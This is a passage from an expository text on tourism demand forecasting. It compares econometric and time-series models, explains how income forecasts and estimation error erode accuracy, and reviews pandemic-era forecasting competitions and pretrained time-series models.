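The other four econometric models had higher average errors than both benchmarks at every horizon. One quarter ahead, only the static regression was significantly worse than the no-change forecast. Four quarters ahead, the reduced ADLM was also significantly worse at the 5% level, as were the VAR and the Johansen ECM at the 10% level.

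No-change forecasts have large errors when demand is growing fast. For Sweden, the error one quarter ahead was 18.4%, compared with 6.4% for both the TVP model and seasonal ARIMA. If spending rose throughout the test period, that error implies annual growth of about 22%. Without Sweden, the average no-change error falls from 6.5% to 6.0%, and the TVP model's lead shrinks from 1.3 percentage points to 0.8.

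An error correction model can also match the benchmarks. Shen and colleagues forecast UK holiday visits to seven countries, and the average errors over all horizons were 2.79% for the Johansen ECM, 2.80% for the seasonal no-change forecast and 2.83% for seasonal ARIMA. The ADLM, VAR and TVP models had errors between 4.3% and 4.6%. The ECM was most accurate one and two quarters ahead, the no-change forecast three and four quarters ahead, and seasonal ARIMA eight quarters ahead. These percentages may be errors in logged visits, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the errors.

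Earlier studies disagreed as well. Song and colleagues list six, published between 1989 and 2003. Econometric models forecast best in three of the four studies that used annual data and in neither of the two that used quarterly data. Song co-wrote those three. In the other study that used annual data, by Christine Martin and Stephen Witt, the no-change forecast was best one year ahead and an ordinary regression was best two years ahead.

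Song and colleagues suggest that data frequency may explain the pattern, since quarterly series have more complicated long-run relationships. If so, econometric models should do well on yearly data, but naive forecasts were hard to beat on the competition's yearly series.

### When an income forecast cancels the gain

An econometric model with the right causes can forecast less accurately than a time-series model because the forecaster has to predict those causes first. Suppose the true income elasticity of demand is 2. Income has grown by 2% a year on average and demand by 4%, so a time-series model forecasts another 4%. Next year, income grows by only 1% and demand by 2%.

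| Forecast | Income growth assumed | Demand growth forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series model | – | 4% | 2 points |
| Econometric model, actual income | 1% | 2% | 0 points |
| Econometric model, average income growth | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| Econometric model, optimistic income forecast | 3% | 6% | 4 points |

The econometric model has no error in an ex post test, which uses actual income. In practice, income must be forecast. If that forecast is one point too high, the econometric model is no more accurate than the time-series model, and if it is two points too high, the econometric model's error is twice as large as the time-series model's.

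We can calculate when the econometric model wins on average. Let G be the variance of income growth around its mean, V the variance of the error in forecasting income growth, h the variance of the noise in demand and β the income elasticity. If past growth doesn't help to predict future growth, the mean squared errors are

time-series model: β²G + h
econometric model: β²V + h

The econometric model forecasts demand better only if V is smaller than G, meaning that its income forecasts are more accurate than assuming average growth every year. A higher elasticity increases both the gain from a good income forecast and the loss from a bad one.

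Suppose income growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, noise in demand has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the income elasticity of demand is 2. The typical error is then 3.6 points for the time-series model and 2.0 points for the econometric model with actual income. If the income forecast is typically wrong by 1 point, the econometric model's error rises to 2.8 points. If the forecast is typically wrong by 1.5 points, the error rises to 3.6 points, the same as the time-series model's.

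Prices can be even harder to predict, because the relative price of a destination depends on the exchange rate. If the relative price follows a random walk, the best forecast of its change is zero. Even an accurate estimate of the price elasticity then adds nothing to a forecast based on current prices.

Delayed responses are an exception. In the Engle–Granger error correction model for France, a 1% rise in the relative price cuts spending by 0.75% in the first year and by a further 0.73% in the second. A forecaster who has already seen the price rise can use the second-year figure without predicting any prices.

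A rough calculation suggests how much of the TVP model's lead in the 25 destinations would survive. One quarter ahead, its root mean square percentage error was 6.56%, compared with 7.44% for seasonal ARIMA. Independent errors add in squares, so it would take an extra error of

√(7.44² − 6.56²) = 3.5 points

to remove the lead. With an income elasticity of 2, that corresponds to an income error of about 1.8%, which would be large for a single quarter. But with a price elasticity of one, an unexpected 3.5% movement in the exchange rate would be enough. Three quarters ahead, the TVP model's lead over the no-change forecast is much smaller. An extra error of about 1.7 points would remove it, equivalent to an income error of only 0.8%.

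### Why ex post tests don't help a VAR

In an ex post test, single-equation models use actual incomes and prices, while a VAR still relies on its own forecasts of them. One quarter ahead, the VAR doesn't need those forecasts because its equations contain only past values, so it also can't use that quarter's actual income.

The errors of the VAR and the two benchmarks in the 25 destinations are therefore close to what a forecaster could have achieved at the time, apart from the effects of delays and later revisions in the data. Both benchmarks were more accurate than the VAR at every horizon. The TVP model's smaller errors depend on information that no forecaster had at the time.

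A researcher could make a VAR forecast conditional on the actual path of income by calculating which shocks would have produced that path. The forecast's accuracy would depend partly on how the researcher chose the shocks. With a Johansen ECM, the forecaster can either run the whole system forward or put actual incomes and prices into the demand equation alone.

Testing the same equation with actual incomes and prices (ex post) and with forecasts of them (ex ante) shows how much errors in those forecasts reduce accuracy. In *Tourism Demand Forecasting in Normal and Crisis Times*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used both designs to compare several versions of an ADLM with time-series benchmarks.

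### Weak variables and too many coefficients

Knowing future income and prices doesn't guarantee a better forecast. Shen and colleagues added these variables to their structural time series model for the three countries where they could. The average error rose from 4.7% to 6.2% for Australia and from 1.1% to 1.2% for Spain, but fell from 5.2% to 3.9% for Canada. These were ex post forecasts, which use the actual values of income and prices, so errors in predicting those values can't explain the larger errors for Australia and Spain.

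Part of the reason is that every extra coefficient brings estimation error. As a rule of thumb, estimating k coefficients from T observations by least squares multiplies the mean squared forecast error by about

1 + k/T

An ADLM with 20 coefficients estimated from 100 quarters of data therefore starts with a mean squared error about 20% higher than if the coefficients were known. With nine coefficients and 25 years of annual data, the increase is about 36%. A no-change forecast avoids this increase because it has no coefficients to estimate.

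Including a variable that affects demand can still make forecasts worse. Suppose the true price elasticity is −0.3 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.5. Leaving price out adds 0.3² = 0.09 times the variance of price changes to the mean squared error, while including it adds 0.5² = 0.25 times that variance. Including the variable helps only if its true coefficient is larger in absolute value than the standard error. The earlier Bayesian models of arrivals in Hong Kong fit this pattern, since the version that almost ignored income and prices forecast best overall.

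Tourism researchers often have only weak measures of what causes demand. A consumer price index includes rents and other costs that visitors don't pay, and average GDP in the main source countries is a rough measure of the income of people who travel. Most equations leave out air fares. If the variables follow the true causes only loosely, their estimated effects will be small and uncertain. Past demand, by contrast, already includes the effects of causes that nobody measured, such as a new airline route or a successful advertising campaign.

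### Lagged predictors and bagging

One response to these problems is to use only values of the explanatory variables that the forecaster already knows. Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun (2017), in *Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting*, took up the competition's result and tried to improve models that use explanatory variables. They forecast quarterly arrivals in Australia from six countries with "predictive regressions", which contain only past values of the economic variables. To forecast four quarters ahead, the equation uses income and prices from this quarter and earlier ones, so it needs no separate forecasts of them, but the resulting forecasts can't reflect changes in income or prices during the coming year.

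They also addressed the instability of general-to-specific selection, in which a small change in the data can decide whether a variable stays in the equation. If a variable with a coefficient of 1.0 is just significant, it might lose significance with one more quarter of data and be dropped, so that it no longer affects the forecast at all.

Bagging, or bootstrap aggregation, makes this less abrupt. The researcher creates many artificial samples by drawing repeatedly from the original data, selects and estimates a model on each, and averages the forecasts. If the variable survives in 60 of 100 samples with a coefficient of about 1.0, its average effect is about 0.6.

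Bagging improved the regressions' forecasts in almost all settings, but not in the period after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008. Prices, exchange rates and output had predicted arrivals reliably up to the third quarter of that year, after which forecasters needed to rethink the relationships. Bagging reduces the noise in the estimates by averaging over samples of old data, which can't show how travellers will respond after their behaviour changes.

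### Machine learning and pretrained models

Pretrained models are a newer way to forecast from past data. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes how a developer trains such a model on a large and varied collection of time series. The model can then forecast a new series from its history without new estimation, which is called "zero-shot" forecasting. Zero-shot forecasting could suit tourism, where many series are too short to estimate more than a few coefficients.

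Much of the recent evidence comparing pretrained time series models with econometric ones comes from finance and macroeconomics, so it bears on consumer demand only indirectly. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared nine pretrained models with eight econometric ones in forecasting the volatility of 50 shares, currencies and futures one, five and 22 days ahead. The pretrained models did not outperform the econometric ones as a group. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, had a lower average loss than a leading econometric benchmark at every horizon, and the difference was small.

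The econometric benchmark regressed volatility on its own averages over the past day, week and month, so the result is good evidence that a simple equation can compete with a large pretrained model, but little evidence on whether income and prices improve forecasts. Accuracy also varied far more among the pretrained models than between the best of them and the benchmark, so testing only one pretrained model could easily give a misleading result.

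Pretraining also makes it harder to hold back data for a fair test. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) cites a 2025 review of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change the MAPE by 8 to 29 percentage points. The series from the 2011 competition have been public for years, in Tcomp and on the competition website Kaggle, so the training data of a more recent model may include the values it is tested on. An ADLM estimated only on the earlier years does not have this advantage.

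To avoid testing a pretrained model on data it may have been trained on, *Foundation or Formula* compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods on newly generated artificial series. *MACROCAST* (2026) takes another approach in comparing pretrained models with a Bayesian VAR and other econometric models on macroeconomic data. At each forecast date, the researchers retrain their own model on artificial data from econometric models estimated only on the figures available at that date. The study also tests two public models, Chronos-2 and Moirai 2, as released, without this retraining. For a demand study, the simplest safeguard would be to test every method on observations published after the pretrained model's training ended.

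### Elasticities and conditional forecasts

Even when an econometric model forecasts less accurately than a time-series model, it can provide information that the time-series model can't. In the Australian study, Athanasopoulos and colleagues call the analysis of demand elasticities a major advantage of econometric methods because it helps governments evaluate tourism policies. A VAR adds impulse responses and Granger causality tests, which check whether past values of one variable help predict another. A system of equations can also be used to estimate the probability of a combination of events, as Wu and colleagues did for tourism and economic growth.

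A conditional forecast predicts demand on the assumption that some other event happens. Suppose a French tourist board wants to know what would happen to UK visitors' spending if the pound fell by 10% against the euro. French prices in pounds would rise by 11%, or 10.5 log points. So would prices in the four substitute destinations, which all use the euro. The long-run elasticities from the static regression, −2.258 for the price of France and 0.850 for the price of substitutes, give

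(−2.258 + 0.850) × 10.5 = −14.8

so real spending would eventually be about 14% lower. If only French prices rose, the fall would be about 21%. Exponential smoothing would give the same forecast with or without the fall in the pound, until British visitors had begun to spend less.

A forecaster can also use an elasticity to adjust a time-series forecast. If exponential smoothing predicts demand growth of 4%, based on years in which income grew by 2%, and the government now expects income to fall by 1%, an income elasticity of 2 lowers the forecast by six percentage points, to a fall of 2%. The adjustment helps only if the government's income forecast is more accurate than assuming that income will keep growing at 2%. A ministry that wants to plan for a recession can make the same calculation without predicting whether one will happen.

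## How do the models cope with a sudden break such as the pandemic?

A time-varying parameter (TVP) model can follow an income elasticity that falls by 0.04 a year, because each year's forecast error is small and the errors are in the same direction. A pandemic can cut arrivals by 80% within weeks. At that point the forecaster can't tell whether this is a one-off drop, after which demand returns to its old level, a lasting level shift, or a mix of the two. Liu and colleagues, who forecast monthly arrivals in ten European countries, describe the pandemic as a level shift that began in January 2020 combined with one-off drops during lockdowns.

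### An 80% fall in arrivals, model by model

Suppose arrivals have been steady at 100 and a border closure cuts them to 20, while incomes and prices stay the same. This is a fall of 1.61 in logarithms. The forecaster estimated all the models before the closure.

The static regression depends only on income and prices, which haven't changed, so it forecasts 100 for every later year. An error correction model (ECM) with a speed of adjustment of 0.5 halves the gap in logarithms each year, so it forecasts 45 for the first year, 67 for the second and 82 for the third.

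A vector autoregression (VAR) in growth rates does not pull demand back towards a long-run level. In the earlier two-equation example, the coefficient on last year's demand growth was 0.2. The same coefficient here adds a further fall of 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.32, which takes arrivals down to 14. That example concerned domestic holidays, which lockdowns also stopped. Its income equation had a coefficient of 0.1 on last year's demand growth, so after a fall this large the model would forecast a 15% fall in national income. The 0.1 coefficient came from years in which demand changed by a few per cent, and it can be badly wrong for a much larger change. A cointegrated VAR would bring arrivals part of the way back, as the ECM does.

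For the TVP model, suppose that only the income elasticity can change, that it was 2.0 before the closure and that the logarithm of the income index is 0.5. If each update attributes half of the forecast error to the elasticity, fitted log demand falls by 0.80. The elasticity drops by 0.80/0.5 = 1.6, to 0.4, and the forecast is 45 for every later year. The border closure therefore appears in the model as a change in how travellers respond to income. A 10% rise in income would now raise the forecast by 4%, compared with 21% before.

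The next table shows each model's one-year-ahead forecasts when the forecaster updates it with the latest arrivals. In one case arrivals return to 100 in the first year, and in the other they stay at 20. National income doesn't change in either case.

| Model | Year 1, both cases | Year 2, recovered | Year 3, recovered | Year 2, still 20 | Year 3, still 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static regression | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
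| ECM | 45 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| VAR in growth rates | 14 | 138 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| TVP | 45 | 67 | 82 | 30 | 24 |

The static regression forecasts demand correctly after a one-off drop, but never after a lasting one. The VAR forecasts correctly after a lasting drop, but when demand rebounds it extrapolates the rebound into further growth and forecasts 138 for the second year. The TVP model adapts gradually to a lasting drop, but after a quick recovery its forecasts stay too low for several years. Each model's first-year forecast is the same in both cases because the data up to then are identical.

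### Dummies, error corrections and shorter windows

Re-estimating a model after the closure can also distort its coefficients. Suppose income grew by 2.5% a year over 30 years of data, and demand followed it exactly with an elasticity of 2 until the closure in the last year. Least squares then estimates the elasticity at about 1.6, and the forecast for the next year is 19% too low if the borders reopen completely. One observation changes the estimate this much because its error is very large and it comes at the end of the sample, where income is furthest from its average.

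A dummy variable for the closure year keeps the drop in demand from distorting the estimated elasticity. It takes a coefficient of −1.61 and leaves the elasticity at 2. The oil crisis dummy served the same purpose in the equation for France. The dummy equals one only in the closure year if the drop is a one-off, and stays at one afterwards if the shift is lasting. Liu and colleagues set their lockdown dummies separately for each country. Portugal's cover April 2020 and the first two months of 2021, while Spain's cover April to June 2020 and September 2020 to April 2021.

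The dummy keeps the break from distorting the estimates but provides no information about the recovery. To forecast, the researcher must choose a future value for the dummy. A value of one gives arrivals of 20, one half gives 45 and zero gives 100.

Another remedy is to adjust the next forecast by the latest error. If the static regression was 1.61 too high in logarithms, subtracting 1.61 lowers the next forecast from 100 to 20, which is exactly right if the borders stay closed and 80% too low if they open. The adjustment also makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary years. When errors are independent, carrying forward all of last year's error adds last year's noise to the forecast and doubles the error variance, so a typical error rises from 7% to about 10%.

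Estimating on a shorter window discards data from before the break, but it requires enough data from afterward. China lifted its restrictions on outbound travel at the end of 2022, so a forecaster with data up to February 2023 had only two monthly observations from the new period, too few to show even a seasonal pattern.

### Larger shock variances for the crisis months

A researcher can also keep the crisis months in the sample and give them less weight. Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, do this by letting the size of all the shocks in a VAR jump at the start of the pandemic and then die away. Ordinary stochastic volatility usually changes the variance more gradually.

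Observations are weighted in inverse proportion to their shock variance, so a crisis month with ten times the normal standard deviation has a hundredth of the usual weight. In the 30-year example, the closure would lower the estimated elasticity by less than 0.01. In the TVP example, the update would attribute only 1% of the error to the elasticity, which would fall from 2.0 to 1.97. The next forecast would be 98, which is good if the borders open but nearly as bad as the static regression's forecast if they don't.

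Lenza and Primiceri found that dropping the crisis months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it may understate uncertainty. Suppose the forecast is 100 and shocks normally have a standard deviation of 7%. The 95% interval then runs from 87 to 115. If next year's shocks are likely to be five times as large, the interval should run from about 50 to 200, but forecasters can't learn this from a model estimated without the crisis data.

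*Pandemic Priors*, by Cascaldi-Garcia, gives each pandemic month its own dummy variable and uses a Bayesian prior to control how much of that month's movement the dummy absorbs. If the dummies absorb everything, the result is the same as dropping those months. In an empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic.

### Combining forecasts

Forecasters often average several models because no one knows at first which kind of break has occurred. In the example above, the average of the four forecasts for the first year is 51. If arrivals recover to 100, the average is 49 too low, while the VAR is 86 too low. If they stay at 20, the average is 31 too high, while the static regression is 80 too high. The average avoids the largest error in both cases, although one of the models does better each time.

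In calmer periods, averaging forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have equal error variances and their errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of their average is (1 + r)/2 times that of either forecast. This is a 25% reduction when r is 0.5 but only 5% when r is 0.9, so adding another model with similar errors achieves little.

The weights in a combined forecast need not be equal. In "stacking", the researcher regresses actual demand on the models' forecasts for a held-back period and uses the coefficients as weights. Gao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Time and feature varying tourism demand forecasting*, let the weights change over time and with features of the data. But weights learned before a break may favour models that forecast poorly after it.

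### The first pandemic competition

In July 2020, the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* announced a forecasting competition. Three teams, named after Asia-Pacific, Europe and Africa, forecast quarterly arrivals or hotel nights for 20 countries and regions. The first stage covered 2019, for which results were already known. The second covered 2020 and 2021, though the final scores used only 2021.

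*Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19* (Song, Li and Cai, 2022) reports that the Asia and Pacific team won the first stage by stacking five time-series models, which beat the seasonal naive forecast by 22%. In the second stage, all three teams forecast from past demand alone and then adjusted the forecasts by judgement. The Africa team had also tried models with explanatory variables, but in its tests on data up to 2019 these were less accurate than exponential smoothing applied at several levels of aggregation.

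Each team made its adjustments differently. The Asia and Pacific team chose dates for the start of the pandemic and the recovery, and chose the number of arrivals between those dates. The Europe team used its members' opinions to build an index of each country's exposure to the pandemic. The Africa team quantified expected travel restrictions between groups of countries. Each team produced mild, medium and severe scenarios. The table shows the mean absolute scaled errors (MASE).

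| Period and scenario | Asia and Pacific | Europe | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 2021, mild | 7.47 | 9.10 | 9.68 |
| 2021, medium | 4.41 | 6.09 | 6.93 |
| 2021, severe | 2.51 | 3.35 | 4.29 |
| Overall | 1.91 | 2.48 | 3.04 |

The overall score gives 40% of the weight to 2019 and 60% to each team's best scenario for 2021, which was the severe one for all three teams. A forecaster would have had to pick a scenario in advance, and choosing the medium one would have made the error 62% to 82% larger.

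The more pessimistic teams ranked higher for 2021. In the medium scenario, the Asia and Pacific team predicted an average recovery of 36%, the Europe team 51% and the Africa team 58%. This makes it hard to credit the winner's statistical method for its success in the second stage. The winner's forecasts for Finland and Bulgaria were much too low. All three teams made their largest errors for the same seven destinations, including Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Thailand.

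### The second competition

In the second competition, 24 teams forecast monthly Chinese travel to 20 destinations from August 2023 to July 2024. Under the original rules in the International Institute of Forecasters' *Tourism Forecasting Competition amid COVID-19 Round II*, teams received arrivals data up to February 2023 and could use any other public data until the deadline of 31 July. In their review, Song, Li and Wu conclude that combinations generally beat single models and that explanatory indicators improved accuracy.

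The second conclusion differs from that of the 2011 competition, in which pure time-series methods beat models with explanatory variables. The change in circumstances probably explains much of the difference. In a stable market, past arrivals already reflect most of the information in income and prices. In early 2023, flight schedules and web searches gave some indication of how quickly Chinese travellers would return, while past arrivals gave almost none.

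Li and Ruan, who won the contest for central forecasts, used no income or price variables. They combined 13 models fitted to data up to 2019 to forecast what arrivals would have been without the pandemic, and multiplied each destination's forecast for July 2024 by its own "recovery coefficient". They estimated arrivals in June 2023 from searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu and the number of direct flights, and joined the two points with an average of three curves. This resembles an ECM in which the forecasters set the long-run level and the path towards it themselves.

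The recovery coefficients came from scores of one to five for travel policy, distance and recovery so far. With an average score of 2.0, Canada had a coefficient of

0.45 + 0.10 × 2.0 = 0.65

so the forecast endpoint was 65% of the level without a pandemic. The published coefficients don't always follow this formula. It gives 0.82 for Mexico, but Li and Ruan used 1.0 because Chinese travel there had already largely recovered. Judgement evidently mattered, and it helped on average. Without the coefficients, the average MASE rises from 2.2 to 3.7.

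The table compares the winning entry with the organisers' benchmarks. The second column leaves out Taiwan.

| Method | Average MASE, 20 destinations | Average MASE, without Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 2.15 | 1.85 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.42 | 2.53 |
| No change | 2.49 | 2.61 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.82 | 2.95 |
| Seasonal no change | 3.18 | 3.32 |

The winning entry had an error 11% lower than seasonal ARIMA's and was the most accurate of the five methods for 13 destinations. Its worst result was for Taiwan, with an error of 7.8 compared with 0.3 for seasonal ARIMA. Mainland China had suspended individual travel permits for Taiwan in 2019 and hadn't restored them. The team knew this and gave Taiwan its lowest coefficient, 0.6, which was still far too high. Without Taiwan, the winning entry's error is 27% lower than seasonal ARIMA's.

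The entry also shows that combining forecasts has limits. On data for 2018 and 2019, stacking had a MASE of 0.54, compared with 0.95 for the best single model, exponential smoothing. But Li and Ruan had used those years to choose the weights, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A simple average, which does not need weights chosen from the data, scored 0.95, the same as exponential smoothing. The average of the three recovery curves had an error of 2.2, lower than the straight line (2.3) and the logistic curve (2.8) but higher than the quadratic (2.0). A forecaster in July 2023 had no good way of knowing that the quadratic would do best.

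The forecast intervals were too narrow. Although Li and Ruan placed third in the interval contest, their 80% intervals contained the actual figure in only about 53% of months, averaged over destinations, and in no months for Hong Kong and Turkey. The width of these intervals came from models fitted to pre-pandemic data, which is consistent with Lenza and Primiceri's warning about ignoring crisis observations.

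### Searches, flights and dynamic models

Of the new indicators, Baidu searches gave more accurate estimates for early 2023 than flights did, with an average MASE of 1.6 compared with 2.8. For the Maldives, the search-based error was 1.5 and the flight-based error was 11.3. Li and Ruan suggest that flights did worse because airlines restored them faster than they filled them. If flights double but the share of occupied seats falls from 80% to 50%, the number of passengers rises by only 25%.

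Wang and Li (2025), in *Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism with Segmented Combined VARX Models*, used search data in a VAR for travel to Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They split the search index into separate variables for the peak, trough and recovery phases. A search for hotels in Tokyo could then predict a trip in 2019 without predicting one in 2021, when travel was nearly impossible. The split lets a coefficient change at known dates, though the researcher must decide when each phase begins, and it made forecasts more accurate than those from models without it.

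At least one competition entry used the dynamic demand models compared earlier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery*, produced ten forecasts for each destination, including one from an autoregressive distributed lag model (ADLM) and one from a TVP regression, both based on Chinese GDP and relative prices. Five experts then judged which forecasts were plausible. They chose the TVP regression for 12 of the 20 destinations, more often than any other model, and the ADLM for none, because its forecasts didn't fit the observed trends. The team averaged the chosen forecasts and adjusted the results using a survey of 129 people, mostly from the tourism industry.

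The experts' choices are weaker evidence than a record of accuracy, because they show only which forecasts looked credible in 2023. The published scores cover only the final forecasts, so they don't show how much the TVP regression contributed compared with the other models and the survey.

Zhang and colleagues report an average MASE of 1.25, well below the contest winner's 2.15, for the same period and with identical benchmark scores. An entry with that error should have won. The published forecasts may differ from those submitted, or the calculations may differ, so we can't tell from the two figures which method was better.

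Other researchers relied less on economic variables. In *Forecasting China's outbound travel recovery post-COVID-19*, Kourentzes, Saayman and colleagues (2026) scaled a no-pandemic forecast by an S-shaped recovery curve, which was similar to the winner's approach.

### Bootstrap averaging with a Bayesian ADLM

Liu and colleagues tried to make the ADLM itself more robust. Their crisis model has up to 12 lags of arrivals, income and relative prices, and four lags of a global index of travel sentiment. That makes 43 coefficients before any dummies. With so many terms, the model can easily fit the swings of the pandemic and then forecast badly.

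They combined two remedies. One is a Bayesian prior, similar to the one for VARs, that shrinks the coefficients on distant lags. The other is bootstrap averaging (bagging) with 100 artificial samples.

The table shows average MASEs for the ten European countries. For 2019, the ADLMs used actual incomes and prices. For June to November 2023, they used only forecasts of income, prices and sentiment.

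| Model | 2019, 1 month | 2019, 3 months | 2019, 6 months | 2023, 1 month | 2023, 3 months | 2023, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (seasonal in 2023) | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.06 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| ADLM | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| ADLM, bagging | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ADLM, Bayesian | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
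| ADLM, both | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For the 2023 tests, the MASE divides by naive errors from a period that included the pandemic, when those errors were enormous. The lower figures for 2023 therefore don't mean that demand had become easier to forecast.

In 2019, bagging and the prior each improved the ADLM, and together they reduced its error by about 20% at all three horizons shown. Exponential smoothing was still more accurate three and six months ahead, even though the ADLM used the actual incomes and prices.

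In 2023, bagging alone made no difference. The artificial samples all contained the same pandemic, so averaging over them couldn't remove its influence. The prior helped at longer horizons, and combining it with bagging halved the ADLM's error six months ahead. Exponential smoothing did much worse than any version of the ADLM. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the sentiment index, but they didn't test an ADLM without it, and the ADLMs also had lockdown dummies that exponential smoothing lacked, so the index's own contribution is unknown.

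By the 2023 test, late in the crisis, arrivals in most of the ten countries had regained their usual seasonal pattern, and repeating the figure for the same month of 2022 gave errors of around 10%. The combined method was not significantly more accurate than this seasonal naive forecast at any horizon when it had to forecast its explanatory variables. On squared errors, the naive forecast was better up to three months ahead. The naive forecast did best for Croatia, where arrivals had levelled off, and worst for Czechia, where arrivals were still recovering and the ADLMs captured the rise. The test covered six months, so it included only one six-month-ahead forecast per country, and none of its forecasts covered the closure of borders or their first reopening.
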